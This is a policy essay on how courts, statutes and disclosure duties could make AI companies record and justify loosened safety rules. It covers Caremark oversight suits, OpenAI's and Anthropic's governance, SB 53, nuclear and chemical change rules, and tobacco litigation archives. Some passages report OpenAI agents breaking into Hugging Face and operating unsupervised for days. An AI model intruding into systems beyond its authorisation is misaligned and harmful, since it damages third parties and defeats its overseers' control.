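Suits for failed oversight are named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling the company's main risks, or if they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* called failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

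In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people in 2015. A shareholder inspected the company's records and found that managers had received positive listeria tests in the years before the outbreak. He found no record of the board discussing those results, of a committee responsible for food safety, or of a schedule for the board to consider food safety. The minutes did record some favourable reports about hygiene.

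Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court thought this was insufficient for a company that made only ice cream, since food safety was "mission critical" to it. At this early stage of the case, the court inferred from gaps in the records that the board had made no real effort to oversee food safety, without having to decide what a good testing programme would have looked like.

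The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages through inspection. The shareholders found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, that its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and that managers had no regular duty to report safety problems to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive emailed the directors to dispute critical press reports and invited them to an optional call. The shareholders could not find minutes showing that the board had regularly discussed safety before the crashes. The judge inferred that it had not, and let the main claim against the directors proceed. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

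Roy Shapira of Reichman University argued in *A New Caremark Era* (2021) that wider inspection rights did much to revive these suits. The legal test had hardly changed, but plaintiffs who had once relied on newspaper reports could now describe what a board had and hadn't discussed. *Marchand* and *Boeing* fit his account well, though both also involved deaths and a risk that was central to the company's business. The 2025 amendments cut back some of these rights, so shareholders like Boeing's would now have to meet the higher standard to see directors' emails. They would still get the minutes, and the lack of safety discussions in the minutes was the most important part of the Boeing shareholders' case.

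### Oversight is not the same as a good decision

A *Caremark* claim is much weaker if the board considered the risk, even badly. After a major cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds was disclosed in 2020, shareholders sued, alleging that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its own committees for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. It thought the reporting might have been poor, but the board had assigned the subject to a committee, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law.

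Courts are reluctant to punish directors for risks that turn out badly, since companies could hardly operate if every failed judgement led to personal liability. But that reluctance also makes *Caremark* a poor substitute for review of a loosened safety policy. Suppose the researcher's memo had reached the board and the directors had discussed it for an hour before approving the four-day test. Minutes showing this would help defeat an oversight claim. If an agency had made the same decision, a reviewing court would also ask why it had rejected the obvious alternative of delaying the launch.

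Safety is plausibly mission critical at a company that builds frontier models, and California's frontier AI law strengthens that case because a developer can now face penalties for breaking its own published framework. Directors who knew that managers were skipping a required test and did nothing would be in a much worse position than the SolarWinds board. But a company can choose which commitments to put in the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI wrote a separate, narrower framework for that purpose in May 2026, which omits some of the commitments in its older one.

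### OpenAI's committee and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's for-profit business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints those directors, and Microsoft held 27% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI has not yet listed its shares on a stock exchange, so members of the public can't simply buy one and demand the minutes.

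Shareholders who sue to enforce the balancing duty itself must also own at least 2% of the company between them, under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law. The foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI when the company restructured, and its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so 2% would be worth about $15 billion. Inspection demands and *Caremark* suits have no such minimum.

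Shareholders would have difficulty investigating the Safety and Security Committee even if they owned enough stock, because it belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Section 220 lets a shareholder inspect a company's own records and some records of its subsidiaries, but the nonprofit is the for-profit company's parent. A shareholder could therefore ask for the for-profit board's minutes but probably not for those of the committee, which can stop a release, unless the committee had given them to that board.

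The committee's powers come partly from agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before allowing the restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In decisions about safety and security, directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter may attend the for-profit board's meetings and receives the information its directors get, but he can't join that board while he chairs the committee.

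Directors have much stronger inspection rights than shareholders. Section 220 lets them examine "other corporate records" as well as the closed list available to shareholders, for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company has to prove that a purpose is improper. A director of the invented company could ask for the researcher's memo. Most of OpenAI's directors sit on both boards and have this right at both, but Kolter has it only at the nonprofit. He has a right to receive what the for-profit board receives, but that would not help him if managers kept a problem from that board, as former directors said happened in 2023.

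California's attorney general can get information from OpenAI without owning shares or showing a credible basis for suspicion. OpenAI agreed to give him the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights, to notify him before materially changing the committee's authority, and to make senior executives available every quarter. It must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". If the nonprofit plans to consent to certain major changes, such as a sale of control, he gets at least 21 days' notice with all the material facts, and can request more information.

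The agreement does not require OpenAI to keep minutes of the committee's reasoning, send them to the attorney general or explain why it approved a release. He could ask about a shortened test at a quarterly meeting, and OpenAI might answer fully, but its detailed duty to supply facts applies to the sale of the company, not to the release of a model. He could also investigate under his general power to supervise charities.

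Delaware's attorney general secured similar commitments, with advance notice of significant governance changes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes her as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". These two officials come closer than anyone else to being standing reviewers of OpenAI's safety decisions for the public. But they can choose not to review those decisions, and the agreements don't require them to publish what they learn.

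### Anthropic's shareholders, founders and trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its shares are now much easier to buy. It completed its initial public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Few people would hire lawyers to protect an $83 investment, but a holder of one share has the same right to demand an inspection as a large fund.

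New shareholders have little power to challenge earlier decisions. In a Delaware derivative suit, the plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the alleged wrong occurred. Someone who bought shares in November 2026 therefore couldn't sue over the board's approval that February of a policy that moved away from firm commitments, and would struggle to justify an inspection meant only to prepare that suit. If the same shareholder suspected that managers had violated the policy in December, some records from February might be relevant and obtainable.

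The threshold for suing to enforce the balancing duty is also much lower at a listed company. Shareholders need 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which many investment funds could easily hold. Winning would be harder than meeting the threshold. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society, and Delaware law generally protects directors who make an informed, disinterested choice about the balance.

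Public shareholders also have little power to replace directors whose decisions they dislike. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for the offering, the financially disinterested trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

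The trustees are better placed than public shareholders to act on what they find, because they can remove directors. They are not directors, so they don't automatically have a director's inspection rights. But the trust holds its own class of stock, which should make it a shareholder under section 220, and checking whether the directors it elected are doing their job looks like a proper purpose. The directors could ask for much more, including internal messages about a skipped test. The trust's choice of directors therefore matters, because a director who never asks for such messages adds little to the record.

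No attorney general has agreements with Anthropic like those with OpenAI, because Anthropic did not begin as a nonprofit with charitable assets to protect. Officials would have to rely on subpoenas or on laws that apply to AI developers generally.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Minutes showing that directors received a warning in a bad quarter and postponed a launch would be more convincing evidence than any description in a securities filing. But the company decides whether investors see the minutes, unless a dispute gives shareholders grounds to inspect them.

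### Better minutes or thinner ones

The 2025 amendments were meant to reward companies for keeping formal records. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article says that companies with thorough and consistent board documentation can use the new protections. A company with no minutes risks having to produce emails instead. *Marchand* and *Boeing* give directors another reason to record safety discussions, since a court may infer that an unrecorded discussion never happened. Renck advises boards to make their minutes detailed enough to support later statements to shareholders, and to give important subjects more space than trivial ones.

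The amendments also make uninformative minutes less risky for companies. Once minutes exist, the exception for missing minutes no longer applies, and the statute sets no standard for how informative they must be. Before 2025, a judge could order a company to produce emails because its minutes were vague. In *Dayforce*, the shareholders complained that the minutes noted only that the board had gone into a private session, but they didn't get the emails. A board could take this as permission to discuss the most sensitive part of a safety decision in private and write down as little as possible.

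It is too early to know which effect is stronger. Most likely, minutes will show more often that directors discussed safety but will rarely explain what they concluded and why. An entry such as "The committee reviewed the revised cyber threshold for 40 minutes and approved it" would help directors answer a *Caremark* claim and would make emails harder to obtain. It would also identify who approved the change, which the public did not learn about the GPT-4 release in India. But it would leave out the old threshold, the model's score and any objection from the staff who ran the tests.

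## Requiring written reasons when a safety rule is loosened

Company law doesn't require managers to record the old threshold, the test score and the objections when they loosen a safety rule, but a statute could. California already requires large AI developers to publish a reason for some changes, New York and Illinois will soon do the same, and a European code goes further.

### What AI laws already require

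Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

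The statute doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain, so a single sentence might be enough. The 30-day limit also seems to let a company change the rule first and explain later, possibly after releasing a model under the new rule. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's self-harm rules would almost certainly fall outside it.

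A dishonest justification is riskier for a company than a thin one. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a company claimed that better science had led it to raise a threshold, but its emails showed that it wanted to beat a rival's launch. California's attorney general could argue that the justification was misleading, but would first have to obtain the emails.

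The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's duty almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and it takes effect in January 2027. A developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

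Illinois will have the same 30-day duty, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the law's framework and audit requirements. The important addition is the annual audit. The state senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives an independent auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. If the company has materially departed from its duties, which include following its own framework, the auditor's report must contain "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale". An outsider would therefore have to write down why the company skipped a test. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy. The company chooses the redactions, but it must describe and justify them as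 far as it safely can (DLA Piper, 2026).

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each new version of a framework needs a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the version's approval. Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least once a year after putting a model on the market, and record "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". Unlike California's and New York's duties to give reasons, the code covers exceptions as well as changes, but it doesn't require signatories to publish the assessment.

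None of the three state laws requires a company to assemble a file of the records behind a change to its framework. A reviewer needs that file to check the company's published justification. For example, a company might announce that it had revised its cyber threshold "to reflect the latest evidence". The file would contain the evidence, an earlier draft with a stricter threshold, and perhaps an email from a tester who preferred that draft.

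### What Anthropic and OpenAI explained

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it explained itself at much greater length than these laws seem to require. Its announcement gave three main reasons. First, Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and the results of a long laboratory trial were also ambiguous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had described the top standard as "currently not possible".

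In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

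Anthropic also explained that it rejected one alternative, defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The car-safety regulator, by contrast, dropped its airbag rule without considering the obvious alternative. But Anthropic didn't discuss another option in its announcement, which was to keep the pledge to pause and use the old policy's escape clause when necessary. That clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. GovAI considered this option and preferred an open revision, because the clause would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

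GovAI found that Anthropic's new policy had dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explanation. A government agency that did this could lose in court on that point alone. Anthropic may have had a good reason, and it is still working on these risks, which it includes in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with SB 53.

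If only the compliance document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the duty to justify changes may never have applied to the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A court might disagree, since the statute defines a framework broadly as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the policy seems to fit that definition. But a developer could put its minimum commitments in the statutory document and its more demanding ones in a voluntary policy, then argue that it could loosen the voluntary policy without giving any reason.

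The public knows that Anthropic's board approves such changes, but not how the directors voted, whether the trustees it consults had doubts, what staff who opposed the rewrite said, or how much revenue the company expected to lose from a pause. Karnofsky's longer post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, gives more detail, but only as his personal views.

Smaller revisions get less attention, and their reasons can be harder to check. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company explained in its changelog that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic first put the standard into effect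 eight days later. The changelog doesn't show whether the company could have met the old wording, though the internal file probably would.

OpenAI's reasons are less complete. In April 2025 it loosened its Preparedness Framework, which had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

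On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cyber risk, which committed it to pausing development under the old framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports only that Astra "may have reached" the threshold. OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had shown how urgent they were. Constantin quotes a company leader who wanted to prepare for other developers reaching the same capabilities.

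These are sensible motives, but they don't explain why two weeks was long enough. To judge that, a reviewer would need the results behind the Critical rating, a list of the safeguards in place when work resumed, and any advice to wait longer. It is also unclear who was responsible for the framework at the time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, but the company denied this. A dated page naming the person who approved the restart would make that dispute much less important.

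### How nuclear plants record a change

Nuclear plants replace parts and revise procedures too often for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve every change. The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make some changes without prior approval, as long as they don't alter the technical specifications in its licence and stay within the plant's safety analysis, the document that shows how the plant would cope with accidents.

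The operator first screens out changes that don't affect anything in the safety analysis. Engineers then test the rest against eight criteria, and a change that meets any of them requires a licence amendment. The first four cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment. The next two cover changes that would create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result. The seventh covers changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the eighth covers departures from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis.

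Suppose an operator wants to replace an emergency cooling pump that reaches full speed in 10 seconds with one that takes 12. The engineers would have to show in writing that the reactor stays within its limits in every accident where the analysis relies on that pump. If they could show this only by switching to a less conservative computer model, the operator would probably need the NRC's approval under the eighth criterion.

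The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why it concluded that it didn't need an amendment. It keeps records of physical changes until its licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. The full evaluations can stay at the plant, where inspectors may read them.

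### How chemical plants authorise a change

In 1974 engineers at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe. Their only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

The 1992 US rule 29 CFR 1910.119(l) is meant to prevent this kind of improvisation at sites with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Each company must have written procedures for managing changes, except like-for-like replacements. Before making a change, it must address the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. The company doesn't send this paperwork to the government, but it must audit its own compliance at least every three years.

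An AI company could adopt most of this immediately. The question about how long a change will last seems especially useful, because a temporary exception for one launch can easily become the rule. But neither the nuclear nor the chemical rule expressly requires engineers to record which alternatives they rejected or which colleagues disagreed.

### Compliance and box-ticking

Companies have broken both rules, and have sometimes completed the paperwork but still missed the danger. At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, the operator routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis assumed it would normally move only about a third. An engineer's complaints helped expose this, and in 1997 the NRC fined the operator $2.1 million for many violations at the plant.

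Before installing new steam generators in 2010 and 2011, the operator of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California wrote an evaluation concluding that the main design changes needed no licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others, and the plant never produced power again. The NRC's inspector general found in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in the evaluation when they reviewed it in 2009. The written evaluation didn't prevent the mistake, but it let investigators check what the engineers had assumed.

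At BP's Texas City refinery, managers began a change review before placing a large office trailer near a hazardous unit. The US Chemical Safety Board found that staff moved in before anyone had closed the review's safety items. An explosion in 2005 killed 15 people, all in or near trailers. When the workplace regulator later inspected refineries across the country, it found that failures to manage change were among the common violations.

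The accidents these rules prevented are much harder to count, because no comparable group of American plants ran without them. But the failures suggest that a form works only if someone outside the project reads it and can insist on an answer.

The nuclear rule also depends on a safety analysis that a regulator has already accepted. AI developers write their own safety policies, and in the United States no regulator licenses their models. A similar rule for AI would therefore produce a written evaluation, but no regulator would decide whether to allow changes that failed it.

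### A one-page record for an AI company

The invented company's managers raised the limit on unsafe replies from 1% to 3% in a chat that its software later deleted. A one-page record of the same decision might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old rule | A model fails the test if more than 1% of its replies to users in distress are unsafe. |
| New rule | A model fails if more than 3% are unsafe. This applies only to the chatbot planned for April. |
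| Evidence | 48 of 2,000 test replies were unsafe (2.4%), and 9 of those could have helped someone to hurt themselves. The true rate is probably between 1.8% and 3.2%. The previous model scored 0.8%. |
| Alternatives | Retrain and retest: rejected because it takes five weeks. Launch for adults only: rejected because age checks aren't ready. Send users in distress to the previous model: rejected because of the cost of running both. |
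| Objections | A researcher on the test team thinks 3% is too high and wants to keep the previous model for users in distress. The head of product replies that weekly monitoring will catch problems. |
| Commercial considerations | A rival plans to launch on 14 April. The sales team expects a five-week delay to cost $6 million. |
| Decider | The head of product, who has read the full test report. |
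| Date | 1 March, before the new limit took effect. |
| Expiry | 31 May. The limit then returns to 1% unless someone signs a new record. |

A reviewer could learn three things from this in five minutes. The company had a safer option that required no delay, and turned it down because of its cost. The head of product's answer about monitoring doesn't address the researcher's proposal. The true failure rate might be above even the new limit.

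The page does well on three of the five tests for a reviewable record, because the company wrote it at the time, it gives reasons, and it names who made the decision. It only partly meets the fourth, completeness, because it summarises the evidence. A reviewer would need links to the test report, the earlier drafts and the managers' messages to check the summary. The page fails the fifth test because it gives no one outside the company a right to read it, which only a law or an enforceable agreement could do.

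A company could also game the form. It could fill in the page in September and date it 1 March, although software that timestamps and locks each entry would make this difficult. It could list only alternatives that nobody would choose, leave out the 9 most dangerous replies, or write "no objections" after giving staff an hour to respond on a Friday evening. It could also make a temporary limit permanent by signing a new record every three months.

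The hardest trick to catch would leave the limit at 1% but change how the test is scored. Suppose the test team decides that replies that mention a method of self-harm without giving instructions are "borderline" rather than unsafe. If 30 of the 48 unsafe replies fit that description, only 18 are left and the score falls to 0.9%, so the chatbot passes without any change to the rule. The nuclear rule's eighth criterion is meant to catch this kind of change. An AI version should likewise require a record whenever a company changes how it runs or scores a test, with results under both the old and new methods.

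### Speech, trade secrets and security

A company might argue that a duty to explain itself violates its right to free speech. American law allows the government to require some factual disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no fee" services must warn clients about other costs. But a duty to express opinions is harder to defend. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. It reached a similar conclusion that year about a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to show those assessments only to the state, so keeping a company's explanations confidential doesn't remove the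 free speech problem.

The old limit, the new limit and the test score are facts, so a duty to disclose them should be fairly safe in court. A duty to explain why the company considers 3% acceptable is less safe, because it requires an opinion. The state could reply that both 2024 cases concerned companies' views about other people's speech, whereas a test for help with biological weapons concerns the safety of the company's own product. That reply seems persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks but weaker for a rule about how a chatbot discusses suicide, which a company could describe as an editorial choice. A careful statute would separate the duty to disclose facts from the duty to give reasons, so that the first would survive if a court struck down the second.

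In December 2025 Musk's company xAI cited trade secrets when it sued to block another disclosure law, a California statute that makes developers reveal information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public.

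That argument is much less convincing against a record of a loosened rule. A competitor could gain something from a list of datasets, but would learn little about how to build a model from the fact that 48 of 2,000 replies were unsafe. Some entries would be sensitive, such as a launch date or an unreleased model's abilities. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. A company could still redact everything except the date and the new limit, which is a reason to let somebody read the full version.

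Security is a better reason for secrecy. If a record revealed that a filter often missed dangerous requests written as fiction, attackers would know what to try. The company should be able to withhold that passage until it has fixed the weakness. But if the company shortened a test because the launch was late, it could publish that reason immediately, because it would not help an attacker.

### Delay, and exceptions that nobody calls a change

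A one-page record would probably take an hour or two to write, which is trivial for a decision that affects millions of users. Writing one for each of the many small adjustments engineers make every week would be a serious burden. A screening step like the nuclear rule's would help by requiring a record for raising a limit but not for rewording a refusal. Staff may also write more guardedly if they expect outsiders to read the record.

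In an emergency, the company should be able to loosen a rule before writing down its reasons. If a new filter started blocking the phone numbers of crisis lines, the company should switch it off immediately and write the record within, say, two days. The record would give the dates of the change and the explanation, so a reviewer would know that the reasons were written afterward.

A more serious problem is that a company may not consider an exception to be a change. In February 2026, safety experts argued that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cyber risk, without safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say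 OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) mentions the dispute in reporting on the Hugging Face breach, where the agents reportedly operated on their own for days.

OpenAI's reading may have been correct. But a company that interprets a rule narrowly hasn't modified its framework, so SB 53 would not require it to publish a justification. It would be better to require written reasons whenever a company goes ahead with something that a reasonable employee might think its policy forbids. Whoever made the decision would have to record the competing interpretation and explain why it was wrong.

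Anthropic has shown that a company can report its own exceptions. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of its policy loosened the rule by lengthening the interval to six months, and Anthropic explained publicly that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Its current policy requires its periodic risk reports to discuss departures from the safeguards it described before, but only those Anthropic considers noteworthy.

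### Publishing, depositing or inspecting the record

A public filing reaches the most readers, including journalists, competitors' safety staff and injured families, who could all compare the stated reason with what happened later. It is also the version most likely to be vague, because the company's lawyers will remove whatever might be useful in a lawsuit. They would probably start with the $6 million and the researcher's objection in the sample record.

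A record deposited confidentially with a regulator could be more candid. California already receives private summaries, normally every three months, of developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and it exempts them from public-records requests. If a company had to deposit its record before a loosened rule took effect, it couldn't invent a different reason a year later. But the records would be of little use if nobody had the time or expertise to read them, and a government office holding every developer's secrets would attract hackers. To reduce that risk, the company could keep the record and deposit only a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprint would prove when the company wrote the record, but the regulator would have to ask for the text to learn the reasons.

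The third option is to let an outside expert inspect the file at the company. The closest thing in Anthropic's policy is external review of its risk reports. Anthropic gives every section of a report under review to at least one outside reviewer, redacting only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any claims they dispute, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

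The public still can't check most of the underlying evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. That may be a legitimate worry, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. They do know that the material exists and that someone outside the company thought it important.

Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trust requests one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company can reach that threshold if it sees AI double the overall rate of progress or expects it to. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the wording to make clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's stated reason in the changelog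 is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement.

A change that makes the threshold harder to reach could therefore delay a required review. Nothing in the changelog suggests Anthropic intended this. But a reviewer with the July file could check the company's measurements from when it changed the text, and whether anyone had pointed out that the change could delay external review.

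Anthropic's external reviewers assess a risk report, not the records behind a policy change, and the company could end the arrangement by revising its voluntary policy. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI (2026) described their task as assessing how the models had behaved. Neither arrangement gives outsiders a right to find out why managers loosened a rule.

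Illinois's auditors will have a legal right of access from 2028, and a developer can't make their payment depend on what they find. But they will mainly check whether the developer obeyed the law and its own framework. If the developer raises a threshold openly and publishes two sentences of justification, the auditor may find nothing wrong. The legislature could fix this by also requiring the auditor to compare each published justification with the internal file and report whether they match.

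## What other industries show about litigation records and guarded writing

Lawsuits have made public millions of the tobacco industry's internal documents, which researchers still use. But at General Motors, some employees took no notes in safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. If AI companies had to show outsiders why they loosened a safety rule, they might keep better records, or their staff might learn to write less.

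### How the tobacco files became public

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and for forty years none collected damages. The companies could afford to fight each case until the plaintiff ran out of money, and few internal documents became public.

In May 1994 someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The pages apparently came from a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company. In one memo, from July 1963, the company's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug". Weeks before the package arrived, the heads of the seven largest US tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson sued to get the pages back and lost, and the university's library put them online in 1995.

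The leak mainly exposed one company. In August 1994, Minnesota's attorney general and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, filed a lawsuit that obtained about 35 million pages from the whole industry through discovery. The companies withheld many documents as privileged, but privilege does not protect communications that further a fraud. The judge found evidence that the companies had used lawyers to hide research on smoking and health, and ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of the withheld documents.

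The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay more than $6 billion and to keep two document depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, open to the public for ten years. In November they settled with 46 other states and agreed to put their documents on public websites. Glantz writes on his blog, in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, that British American Tobacco spied on researchers at Guildford.

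UCSF created a permanent archive in 2002 with money from a foundation that the November settlement had funded. It holds documents from the states' litigation against seven major tobacco organisations and from other sources, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Glantz reported that the tobacco collection has at least 17.9 million documents. Researchers have based roughly a thousand articles, books and reports on them. In 2006 a federal judge drew on the industry's files in a ruling of more than 1,600 pages, which found that the main companies had deceived the public for decades. UCSF has since added files from other industries, including more than 6 million documents about opioids. Tasker, who works at the library, reports that 20 academic articles published in 2025 cited its collections.

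The archive came far too late to serve as a review of decisions. The 1963 memo took 31 years to reach the public, by which time smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. Later cases have moved faster, but even a ten-year wait, as with the e-cigarette company Juul, would be far too late for a decision about an AI model. Juul launched its main product in 2015, and by the end of 2025 a settlement with North Carolina had given researchers access to nearly 3 million of its internal documents. Other states' settlements brought the total to 4.9 million by early 2026, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library expects about 7 million in the end.

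State plaintiffs were a large part of the reason the tobacco companies' files became public. They could pay for years of discovery, and they treated publication as part of the remedy. An injured family has little reason to give up money in exchange for publishing millions of files that don't concern it. California and the eight other states that have sued OpenAI could ask for terms like Minnesota's, covering incident reports, drafts of testing rules and the messages about them. Those terms might produce less from an AI company, which may already have deleted its chats, than they did from tobacco companies that had kept their paper for decades.

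### The misread Ford Pinto memo

People can also misread a document once it is public. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Ford knew the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car, could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Ford had supposedly calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than fixing the tank. The evidence was a company document that compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks. The estimated cost was $11 each for 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. The estimated benefit was $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each.

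Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the story in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary by the legal blog Overlawyered, he found that the memo was about American cars in general, not Pintos or Fords specifically. Ford had prepared it in 1973 to argue against a stricter fuel-leak rule that the federal car-safety regulator had proposed. It dealt with rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for its weakness in rear-end collisions. The memo's value for a life came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, not from a forecast of what Ford would pay in lawsuits. The Pinto had also been on sale since 1970, so the memo can't have influenced its original design.

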